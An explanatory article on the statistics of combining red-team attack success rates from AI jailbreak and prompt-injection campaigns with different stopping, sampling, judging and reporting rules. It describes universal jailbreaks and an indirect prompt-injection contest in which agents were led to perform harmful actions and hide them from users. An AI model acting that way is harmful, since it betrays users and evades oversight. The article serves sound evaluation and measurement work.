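# Combining Red-Team Results from Campaigns with Different Sampling, Stopping and Reporting Rules

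## What red-team campaigns record and how their designs differ

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find out how it fails. The US military used the name in the 1960s for exercises that modelled Soviet behaviour, and computer security later adopted it. In AI, the system is usually a language model or a product built on one, and the attackers try to make it do something its developer has forbidden, such as explaining how to make a weapon or leaking a user's private data. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trace this history in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and quote a US executive order that defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". They point out that this definition leaves most details open, including who attacks, with what resources, and how they report what they find.

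Red teams often publish an attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of goals) that succeeded. A widely used model may be red-teamed many times, by its developer, outside firms, government testers and the public. These results can sometimes be combined into an overall picture, depending on how each group chose its attacks, when it stopped and what it published. Readers can't learn these details from the success rate alone.

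The basic unit of the data is the attempt, one try at getting the system to misbehave. A full record of an attempt includes the target system, which is the model or product under attack in one fixed version and configuration, including its standing instructions and the setting that controls how random its output is. The record also includes the goal (the harmful outcome the attacker wants, such as a working phishing email), the attack (a prompt or a whole conversation), the system's response, and the verdict of a judge, the person or program that decides whether the attempt succeeded. A campaign is one organised run of attempts, with its own rules for choosing attacks, stopping and reporting.

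The judge may be a human expert, a script that searches for particular phrases, or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe it as an often highly imperfect stand-in for testers' success criteria. A stricter or laxer judge, a different attack procedure, or a different sample of prompts changes the success rate even when the model stays the same. For this reason, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, objects to treating a harm rate as a property of the model alone.

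### Finding failures and measuring rates

Red teams traditionally looked for examples of failures. One reproducible jailbreak, meaning an attack that bypasses a model's safeguards, shows that a failure is possible and gives the developer something to fix, however many attempts it took to find. Measuring how often failures occur requires knowing the total number of attempts and how the testers sampled them, as well as the number of successes. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teams increasingly produce failure rates, and that people use these rates to rank systems and attack methods.

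*CART* (2026) describes an automated system in which each test helps to choose the next, so that the search follows weaknesses as they appear. The system finds more failures than replaying a fixed list of prompts, but the paper states that its results do not estimate failure rates in real deployment. This limitation follows from the design, which concentrates attempts where the model is weak.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports both a measurement of policy violations and the work of teams searching for jailbreaks. For the measurement, OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations uniformly from users who allow such use, excluded conversations with images or audio, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy. That figure describes ordinary traffic,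 which includes very few attackers. The jailbreaks the teams found provide almost no information about ordinary traffic.

### Three choices that vary

Feffer and colleagues found three kinds of team in the cases they studied: hand-picked experts, crowds of volunteers or paid workers, and language models set to attack other models. The choice of team affects the choice of goals. Crowd workers on a time limit tended to return to harms that were easy to elicit and leave harder ones untested, while experts had more time and explored their chosen risks in more detail. Testers may work through a fixed list of goals and prompts, draw them at random from a larger collection, or choose each attack based on the last response.

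**When testing stops.** The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, a number of attempts that the testers settle in advance. Others are common:

- *First success.* Testers attack until something works and report how long it took. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, often reports this way: Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives times that rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. A variant stops at the third success, or the tenth.
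- *Deadline.* Competitions and bounties usually end on a date, however many attempts people have made by then.
- *No new findings.* Testers stop when the attacks begin to repeat themselves. A near relative appears in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an experiment with a data-dependent stopping time in which three automated runs met a criterion of falling attack diversity at round 12.
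- *Precision target.* Testers stop when the estimate is accurate enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a software tool that does this for model evaluations. In AISI's trials it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs. The tool demands extra data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, because there a single rare success can be the whole point of the test.

Red teams differ in what they publish. Some release counts of everything they tried. Others release only their successes. For example, AISI credits a red-teaming exercise on AI agents, run with the company Gray Swan, with identifying 62,000 vulnerabilities, but calculating a success rate would require the number of attempts. Others report only their best attack. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for jailbreaks against GPT-5.6, then published the success rate of the strongest one it found,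 which was 10.0% on a set of security tasks before further fixes and 0% after. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what teams should publish. Testers shared specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the study's six cases.

### Four recent campaigns

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an automated campaign that the security company Dreadnode ran against Meta's model Llama Scout. In about three hours, the campaign covered 68 goals with 674 attacks and 7,727 individual trials. It used three attack algorithms and four ways of disguising a request, and also tried requests undisguised. The language model Kimi K2 both wrote and judged the attacks. The headline attack success rate is 85%, but the breakdown lists 401 full jailbreaks (59.5% of attacks), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. The 85% matches the 573 "findings"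 reported for the 674 attacks, and at least 152 of those findings must be responses that the breakdown classes as refusals. There was about one full jailbreak for every 19 trials. Anyone combining this campaign with another first has to decide what counts as an attempt and as a success.

The GPT-5.6 card describes two examples of testing by expert teams. Four private organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month from June 3, 2026, looking for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many forbidden requests without redesign. They combined human and automated methods and could read the safety monitor's reasoning, which a real attacker could not. OpenAI changed the safeguards as findings arrived and says it mitigated all of them before launch. AISI ran several rounds in the same way, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and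 expects more testing to find similar ones. OpenAI describes the access, timing and outcome of both exercises but does not report how many attempts were made.

The best documented public competition is Gray Swan's arena for indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 464 participants, 13 models, 41 scenarios and a $40,000 prize pool. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed this in its final reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a second judge scored the reply. Participants chose freely among the scenarios and models, but the organisers disguised the models' names. The competition ran in waves and ended at a deadline.

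Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 for judging and scored 8,648 successes, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts, which counts every unsubmitted attack as a failure. Their rates for single models run from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they warn that uneven effort makes the absolute numbers a poor measure of security in real use. The competition has since become a recurring event, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

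Bounties tend to be far more secretive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all five of its biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI vetted the testers and put all prompts, responses and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward, set July 27 as the end of testing on GPT-5.5 and turned the bounty into a continuing private programme. Outsiders can see from these rules exactly what counts as a win, but they may not learn how many people tried and failed.

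### Five campaigns as a running example

Real campaigns differ in so many ways at once that the effect of any one difference is hard to isolate, so the five campaigns below are invented. They attack the same version of the same model, with the same goals and judge, and differ only in how they were run and what their teams published.

| Campaign | How it ended | Attempts | Successes | Observed rate |
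|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fixed budget used up | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |
| B | Stopped at the third success | 120 | 3 | 2.5% |
| C | Stopped at the first success | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| D | Ended with no success | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| E | Bounty; published successes only | Unknown | 5 | Unknown |

Across campaigns A to D, attacks on this model succeeded in 7 of 660 attempts, or 1.06%. Averaging the four campaigns' rates instead gives 1.6%. The pooled rate gives every attempt equal weight, so D, with 300 of the 660 attempts, lowers it substantially. The average gives every campaign equal weight, so C's 40 attempts count as much as D's 300. The testers in B and C also stopped on a success, which tends to raise a campaign's observed rate above its true rate.

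E fits into neither calculation because the number of attempts is unknown. Its five successes would mean a rate of 1% if the bounty hunters made 500 attempts and 0.01% if they made 50,000. Leaving E out discards five real failures of the model, but adding its successes to the total without its attempts inflates the rate.

### The statistical tools

To do better than adding or averaging, one needs a model of how the data arose. The usual starting point is independent trials: each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the result of one attempt does not change the chances of the next. If testers make n attempts under these conditions, the binomial formula gives the probability of exactly k successes:

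C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k successes among n attempts. If the true rate were 1%, campaign A's attempts (n = 200) would produce exactly three successes about 18% of the time.

The *likelihood function* uses the same formula, but with the data fixed at three successes in 200 while p varies. The likelihood is 0.18 at p = 1%, 0.23 at 1.5%, 0.09 at 3% and 0.007 at 5%. It peaks at the observed rate of 1.5%, which the data support over 5% by a factor of more than 30. These values are not probabilities of p, and they need not add up to 1. According to the likelihood principle, discussed in a later section, this function contains all the evidence that the data carry about p.

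A *p-value* is the probability, if some hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the true rate were 5%, three or fewer successes in 200 attempts would occur about 0.9% of the time, so A's result is evidence against a rate of 5%. This calculation includes results that nobody observed, such as two successes, and which results were possible depends on the stopping rule.

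A *confidence interval* is the set of values of p that such a test does not reject. For A, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. The 95% means that if testers repeated the campaign many times and computed an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval is wide because 200 attempts give only a rough estimate of the rate when successes are rare.

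Bayesian methods assign probabilities to p itself. A *prior* is what someone believed before seeing the data, and a *posterior* is what they should believe afterwards. Kaur applies the simplest form of Bayes' rule to red-team results. The posterior odds between two hypotheses equal the prior odds times the ratio of their likelihoods. Someone who considered only rates of 1% and 3%, and thought them equally likely, would have odds of about 2 to 1 in favor of 1% after seeing campaign A's results, a posterior probability of 67%. A range that holds a given share of the posterior probability, such as 95%, is a *credible interval*. AISI's stopping tool monitors the width of this interval.

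All these tools can be used for *pooling* or *comparison*, which are easy to confuse. Pooling combines data from several campaigns to learn about one quantity, and it makes sense only if all the campaigns provide evidence about that quantity. Comparison is used to find out whether two quantities differ, such as results for two models or for one model before and after a fix. OpenAI's figures of 10.0% and 0% for its strongest jailbreak belong to a comparison, and their average of 5% would not describe any system that anyone tested.

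Comparing campaigns can also serve as a check before pooling them. A had three successes in 200 attempts and D had none in 300. If every attempt in both campaigns had the same chance of success, all three successes would fall in A about 6% of the time. This is some evidence against pooling the two, but far from proof that they measured different things. The check has little power with so few successes, so the case for pooling A with D must be based mainly on how the testers ran them.

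## Whether two success rates measure the same quantity

Before pooling campaigns A and D, or comparing any two success rates, one has to know what each rate estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues borrow their terms for this from statistics and the social sciences. The published rate is an estimate, and the quantity it approximates is the *estimand*. Campaign A's estimate is 1.5%. A second run of the same campaign might give 1% or 2.5%, but the estimand would not change.

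In their framework, three things determine the estimand. The success criteria define which responses an ideal expert, rather than the actual judge, would count as harmful. The goal distribution is the population of goals that the tested goals should represent (a later section covers goals that don't). The conditions are the attacker's knowledge, methods and resources, and the configuration of the target system. Testers also need a rule for combining many attempts into one number, and much of the confusion about success rates comes from this step.

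Two published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, measure different quantities. In the Gray Swan competition, 0.5% of all attempts succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on a benchmark from the same company. Both figures are rates per attempt, but the benchmark's covers only strong attacks.

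Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* means that the estimands are worth comparing. *Measurement validity* means that each reported rate soundly measures its own estimand. They use the analogy of a drug trial, where it would make no sense to compare three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one, however many patients took part. A confidence interval would not help, because it accounts only for sampling noise.

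Comparing two models calls for estimands that differ only in the model. Pooling two campaigns is more demanding because the estimands should match in everything, including the model, unless a known relationship converts one into the other.

### One response against the best of 392

The paper's main case study is a comparison that Yangsibo Huang and colleagues published in 2023. They tested their own jailbreaking method, Generation Exploitation, against an established one called GCG on the model Llama 2 13B Chat, and reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG. For GCG, they generated one response per goal and judged it. For their own method, they generated 392 responses per goal, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and judged that.

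The 0.31 therefore estimates a *one-shot rate*, the chance that a single attempt at a randomly drawn goal succeeds. The 0.89 is close to a *best-of-K rate*, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a randomly drawn goal succeeds, with K = 392. (It is only close because the scoring model sometimes picked the wrong response. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this lowers the rate modestly.)

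The size of the advantage is easy to work out. Suppose that each attempt at some goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The only alternative to K failures is at least one success, which therefore has probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance that at least one of K = 392 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K, or about 98%. This formula assumes that the attempts are independent, which they are not when an attacker learns from each failure.

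So the two rates don't show which method is better. The paper suggests that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 tries, using the intermediate attacks it generates anyway.

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured the effect of repetition alone. Junjie Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreaking methods, scoring each by the best of about 50 attempts, but they gave the unmodified prompts only one attempt each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, that single attempt succeeded for 31% of prompts. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the same 160 prompts, at a setting that makes output very random, the rate reached 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but many of the more elaborate methods seem to have done worse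 than repeating the unmodified prompt 50 times.

Some developers now publish both one-attempt and multi-attempt success rates. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5, the model described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%, so both fell by a little over half. Comparing Opus 4.8's 15-attempt rate with Opus 5's one-attempt rate would wrongly suggest a 27-fold improvement.

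### Converting one rate into the other

Suppose a campaign publishes only that 30 of 100 goals fell within 10 attempts each, and treat this 30% as exact. If all the goals are equally vulnerable, then 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.30, so p = 1 − 0.70^(1/10), and the one-shot rate is 3.5%. If instead 30 of the goals fall to every attempt and the other 70 never fall, the one-shot rate is 30%. The published figure fits both cases, and many in between:

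| How vulnerable the 100 goals are | One-shot rate | Best-of-10 rate | Best-of-100 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally (3.5% per attempt) | 3.5% | 30% | 97% |
| 40 goals at 12.9% per attempt, 60 at zero | 5.2% | 30% | 40% |
| 30 always fall, 70 never do | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Every other pattern gives a one-shot rate from 3.5% to 30%. The one-shot rate can't exceed the best-of-10 rate of 30% because the first attempt is one of the ten.

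The lower limit comes from the shape of the curve 1 − (1 − p)^10, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. Raising a goal's p from zero to 3.5% adds 30 percentage points to the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, but raising it from 3.5% to 7% adds only another 22. So if goals start out equally vulnerable and some become more vulnerable and others less, with the average p unchanged, the best-of-10 rate drops. Equal vulnerability therefore gives the highest best-of-10 rate for a given one-shot rate, and needs the lowest one-shot rate to reach 30%. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality.

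Real goals are seldom equally vulnerable. For Claude Opus 4.5, a benchmark reported by The Decoder found success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If all goals were equally vulnerable, a 4.7% rate for one attempt would imply about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The gap is small at ten attempts but large at a hundred, so either some goals are much harder than others, or repeated attempts at the same goal tend to fail together.

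The spread can also change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses per prompt from Llama 2 models under each of 49 output settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as output became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts and raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. Those small increases hardly affect the average, but they make at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

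A log of individual attempts can distinguish these cases. If the testers made all ten attempts at every goal, equal vulnerability would leave about 25 of the 30 fallen goals with exactly one success. At the other extreme, all 30 would have ten successes. Even if the testers moved on after each goal's first success, the log would show how many goals fell on the first attempt, which would be three or four under equal vulnerability and 30 at the other extreme. The share of all goals that fell on the first attempt directly estimates the one-shot rate. Without logs, that rate often can't be recovered. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because existing data didn't allow the reanalysis they needed, and they found that many papers don't clearly explain how they computed their rates.

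With a full log, one can also calculate the best-of-K rate for any K up to the number of attempts made. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, does this by counting subsets. If M recorded attempts at a goal include k successes, the chance that K of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, K) / C(M, K)

where C counts combinations, as in the binomial formula. Two successes in ten attempts give a best-of-5 rate of 78% for that goal, and averaging over goals gives the rate for the campaign. Putting the observed 20% straight into 1 − (1 − p)^5 would give 67%. This shortcut is too low on average, again because of the curve's shape.

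The recorded attempts must also differ from one another. In one part of that study, each goal had a single fixed prompt and the model ran with almost no randomness, so a hundred attempts amounted to one attempt repeated. The paper recommends checking what share of the responses are distinct.

Predicting success rates for more attempts than were recorded requires an assumption about how vulnerability varies. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success varies across goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit its two parameters to the number of successes at each goal. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted best-of-1,000 rates with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.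 They also found that the ranking of attack methods can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one method had a lower success rate than another with a single attempt but a higher rate by 15 attempts.

Their method works well in these tests, but I would be wary of stretching it much further.

A Beta distribution assumes that every goal has some chance of being achieved on each attempt, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as K grows. A hundred attempts can't distinguish a goal that attacks never achieve from one they achieve once in 100,000 attempts, and extrapolations to larger K depend more on the assumed distribution.

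### Counting prompts or counting responses

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how much a success rate can depend on the unit of counting. Kaur reports that the company tested the model on 328 harmful prompts, and that four of them produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but dividing four by 1,640 would not give the success rate per response, because the four are prompts.

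The share of harmful responses is arguably the more useful figure, since users receive responses, but the card doesn't contain enough information to calculate it. If a prompt was counted when any of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses out of 1,640, a rate between 0.24% and 1.2%. The card reports that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would mix prompts with responses and give the lowest possible rate.

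The running example could have the same ambiguity. Suppose campaign A's 200 attempts were ten attempts at each of 20 goals. Its three successes could all be on one goal or on three different goals, so its best-of-10 rate could be 5% or 15%, while its rate per attempt is 1.5% either way. If campaign C made all 40 attempts at one goal, its testers could truthfully report that they achieved 100% of their goals. The pooled figure of 1.06% for campaigns A to D makes sense only as a rate per attempt.

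Testers who use several attacks can report either the share of goals that at least one attack achieves or the share that the single best attack achieves. If two attacks each work on a different half of the goals, the first figure is 100% and the second is 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using the name "Top-1" for both. OpenAI's figure of 10.0% for its strongest jailbreak against GPT-5.6 is of the second kind.

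### When the judge makes mistakes

All of this takes the judge's verdicts as correct. A judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of real failures that it mistakes for successes. If the true success rate is a, the judge correctly passes TPR × a of all responses and wrongly passes FPR × (1 − a). On average, the testers will report

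expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems each succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the expected measured success rates are 0.60 and 0.46. The judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on the first system, compared with 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. It is therefore more likely to count an attack on the first system as a success, whether or not the attack worked, and its overall accuracy does not reveal this difference.

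Real judges disagree by more than this. The paper cites an experiment by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, who scored one attack with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, reversing the order of the two models.

Anyone who knows both error rates can run the formula backwards:

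a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978). For the two systems above, it gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, both of which equal 0.5. Testers have to estimate the error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration set, a sample of responses whose true labels are known.

The correction works only if the judge does better than chance, meaning its TPR exceeds its FPR. When the two are close, the formula divides by a small number, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable. The error rates must also match the system and attacks being measured. Applying the second system's error rates to the first system's 0.60 gives 0.73 instead of 0.5. Even a calibration set for the right system can give the wrong error rates if testers chose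 it for convenience. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that the correction goes wrong when the judge is less accurate on some kinds of content and the calibration set doesn't contain them in the right proportion.

When successes are as rare as in campaigns A to D, false positives are the main concern. With an FPR of 1%, a model that resisted every attempt would still produce three or more apparent successes in 200 attempts about a third of the time, so all three of A's successes could be mistakes. A calibration set of 100 failed attempts would be too small to rule this out, because even if the judge got all 100 right, its FPR could still be as high as 3%, twice A's observed rate. Campaign D recorded no successes in 300 attempts. At an FPR of 1%, there would have been only a 5% chance of seeing no false positives, so the judge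 that the campaigns share probably has a lower FPR. The simplest check is to read the three responses counted as successes in A.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) did something similar on a large scale, with a panel of three judge models voting on every apparent success. Rechecking removes false positives but can't recover the successes that the first judge missed, which may be numerous. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, put its judge's recall at about 0.2. If a judge catches a fifth of real successes and flags no false positives, a reported rate of 10% means a true rate of 50%. A reported rate of zero still corrects to zero, however many successes the judge missed. The paper treats its corrected figures as illustrations, because it measured recall per type of defect and the formula needs recall per conversational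 turn.

Repeated attempts make false positives more damaging. If a judge has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, it will wrongly count at least one success among 50 failed attempts about 40% of the time. Feng and colleagues include the judge's randomness in each attempt, so their best-of-1,000 rates count judged successes, and some of the increase in success rate with the number of attempts, K, may come from the judge.

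Sometimes the judge can't reach a verdict. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, warn against recording such cases as failed attacks. They argue that this biases every later figure, and that the bias falls on the most evasive and most severe responses.

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate is misleading if the goals are badly chosen. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on prompts about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts in that category with the policy and found that one clearly asked for something it prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Most of the reported successes must therefore have been answers that the policy allowed or didn't clearly forbid.

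## When the reason for stopping can be left out of the analysis

Suppose that campaigns A to D all estimate the same one-shot rate p, and that their judge makes no mistakes. A stopped when it used up a fixed budget, B at its third success and C at its first, while D's team published no reason for stopping. Under certain conditions, an analyst can combine all four records without knowing why any of them ended. This holds even though B and C were bound to end on a success, which may seem like a reason to discount their results.

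### The likelihood principle and the stopping rule principle

*The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) is a book-length defence of this view. Under this principle, the likelihood function of an unknown quantity contains all the information an experiment provides about it. Two likelihood functions contain the same information if they are proportional, meaning that one is a constant multiple of the other.

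In campaign B, the probability that the third success comes on attempt 120 is C(119, 2) × p^3 × (1 − p)^117, because the last attempt has to succeed and the other two successes can fall anywhere among the first 119. A team with a fixed budget of 120 attempts would get exactly three successes with probability C(120, 3) × p^3 × (1 − p)^117, which is 40 times as large at every value of p. At p = 1%, the probability is 0.22% for campaign B and 8.7% for the fixed-budget team. At p = 2.5%, the figures are 0.57% and 22.7%. Under either rule, the result is 2.6 times as probable at 2.5% as at 1%, and according to the likelihood principle the two teams have the same evidence about p.

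Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle*, warn that the principle identifies results that should lead to the same conclusion but doesn't supply the conclusion. It also doesn't imply that the ratio of two likelihoods measures the strength of the evidence, which is a separate, stronger claim they call the strong law of likelihood. Anyone who says that A's data support 1.5% over 5% by a factor of 30 is relying on that law or on Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the ratio.

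The *stopping rule principle* applies the same idea to experiments that collect data one observation at a time. Under this principle, the evidence the data provide does not depend on the rule that ended the experiment. The statistician George Barnard proposed it in the late 1940s because he was reluctant to let an experimenter's intentions affect the conclusions. L. J. Savage, later a leading Bayesian, heard it from Barnard in 1952. In a remark that Berger and Wolpert quote, Savage recalled being shocked that a fellow statistician would defend "an idea so patently wrong", but ten years later he could scarcely believe that anyone resisted it. Barnard eventually supported only a limited version of the likelihood principle. Much of the likelihood principle's fame comes from Allan Birnbaum's 1962 derivation of it from two less controversial principles, which the next section examines.

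### Why the stopping rule cancels

The derivation needs only the multiplication rule for probabilities. In *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions*, Gandenberger (2017) gives it for any series of observations. The derivation is simpler when each attempt either succeeds or fails.

A campaign alternates between attempts and decisions. The team decides whether to make an attempt, sees the result, and decides whether to make another. Write x_1, x_2 and so on for the results, and c_i for the probability that the team continues after its first i results. The probability of a complete record of n attempts, in order, is then

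c_0 × P(x_1) × c_1 × P(x_2) × … × c_(n − 1) × P(x_n) × (1 − c_n)

The final term is the probability of stopping after attempt n. Each P(x_i) is p for a success and 1 − p for a failure. Collecting these terms for a record with k successes gives

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × S

where S, the *stopping factor*, is the product of all the decision probabilities. These may depend on the results so far, on the team's budget or on the weather. If they don't depend on p in any other way, S is the same number whether p is 1% or 3%. It therefore drops out of any comparison between two values of p. It also drops out of Bayes' rule, where it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction.

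The analyst doesn't need to know S, even when it is complicated. Suppose B's team had no stopping rule, but had a 50% chance of giving up after each success and a 1% chance after each failure. S for its record would be 0.99^117 × 0.5^3, or about 0.04. The record would still be 2.6 times as probable at p = 2.5% as at p = 1%, and an analyst who didn't know the team's chances of giving up would calculate the same ratio.

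With a definite rule, S is simpler still. B's actual rule makes the probability of continuing 1 until the third success and 0 after it, so S = 1. (The factor of 40 in the earlier comparison came from counting the possible orders of successes and failures. It doesn't appear here because the formula describes one particular order.)

| Campaign | Contribution of the attempts | Stopping factor |
|---|---|---|
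| A | p^3 × (1 − p)^197 | 1 |
| B | p^3 × (1 − p)^117 | 1 |
| C | p × (1 − p)^39 | 1 |
| D | (1 − p)^300 | Unknown, but constant if it doesn't involve p |

If the campaigns are independent, the probability of all four records is the product of their probabilities. The exponents add up, and the joint likelihood is proportional to

p^7 × (1 − p)^653

The combined likelihood peaks at 7/660, or 1.06%, the same rate as simple addition gives. It is about 6 times as high there as at 2%, and about 280 times as high as at 3%. A's data alone favoured 1.5% over 3% by a factor of only 2.5, so pooling has narrowed the range of plausible rates considerably. The stopping rules of A, B and C had no effect on the calculation. The calculation also assumes that D's stopping rule was harmless, which is uncertain because D's team said nothing about it.

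Bayesians who start from the same prior will therefore reach the same posterior whatever the stopping rules were. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), a course that covers the same problem in measuring detector efficiency, adds an exception: the prior itself may depend on the stopping rule. Some standard priors do. Berger and Wolpert point out that Harold Jeffreys recommended one default prior for a fixed number of trials and another for stopping at a fixed number of events. For B's data, the fixed-budget prior gives an average posterior rate of 2.9%, while the prior for stopping at the third success gives 2.5%. The difference comes entirely from the prior. An analyst who pools campaigns can avoid this difference by choosing one prior for p based on what people knew about the model beforehand.

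### The conditions

The same formula would give p^7 × (1 − p)^653 for any four campaigns with these totals, even ones that nobody should combine. Berger and Wolpert attach several conditions to the likelihood principle, and each has a counterpart in red teaming.

The unknown must be the same quantity in every experiment. Chouldechova and colleagues require this matching of estimands, which the cancellation of stopping rules does not guarantee. If D's goals were harder than A's, there would be two rates, p_A and p_D, and no common rate to estimate. Both stopping rules would still cancel, and the likelihood for the two campaigns would be p_A^3 × (1 − p_A)^197 × (1 − p_D)^300.

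The model must also be correct and fully specified. For campaigns A to D, this means every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Berger and Wolpert advise analysts who doubt the model to make that doubt part of the unknown, which here could mean adding a parameter for how much the success rate varies between goals. In *Frequentist and Bayesian confidence intervals*, Zech defends likelihood methods in physics, but only for clean data and a theory that is complete apart from its parameters. He contrasts physics with medicine and the social sciences, where models are usually too crude for this approach. Red teaming is more like those fields, particularly when attackers learn as they go and p changes during the campaign, a case covered in a later section.

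The record must also be complete, including every attempt in the campaign and anything related to p that influenced the decision to stop. Campaign E fails this condition because, without a count of attempts, the exponent for the failures in the likelihood is unknown. Whole campaigns can also be missing, but that is a problem of selective reporting.

Finally, the choice of experiment must not reveal anything about p. Berger and Wolpert mention the risk that an experimenter picks a design based on prior beliefs. A red team that has already tried the model in private could easily do this.

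### Stopping because of the results

C's observed rate of 2.5% may still seem likely to be too high, because its team would have kept going until something worked. If the true rate is 1% and a hundred teams each stop at their first success, their observed rates will average about 4.7%, because a few lucky teams will succeed on their first or second attempt and report rates of 100% or 50%.

But the lucky teams also make very few attempts. The hundred teams would make around 10,000 attempts to get their 100 successes, so the pooled rate would be close to 1%. The joint likelihood gives each team the right weight because it uses both attempts and successes. C's record, with likelihood p × (1 − p)^39, is weak evidence on its own, favouring 2.5% over 1% by a factor of 1.4.

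A stopping rule that depends on the data can therefore be left out of the likelihood, as long as those data are in the record. The rule still affects p-values and confidence intervals, and some statisticians take this as a reason to reject the stopping rule principle. Their objection is discussed in the next section.

The training experiment in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* illustrates the distinction. It measured how much variety an automated attacker lost during training, and the target was a drop to below 75% of the original variety. Its author, Chris Tava, decided to end training partly for budget reasons, after interim measurements had fallen below the target in all three runs but before taking the final measurements. Because of this decision, the paper calls its confidence intervals "nominal". A likelihood analysis could leave out the reason for stopping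 if the decision depended only on the logged measurements and on a budget unrelated to the attacker's variety. The analysis would still need a model of how the attacker changed during training.

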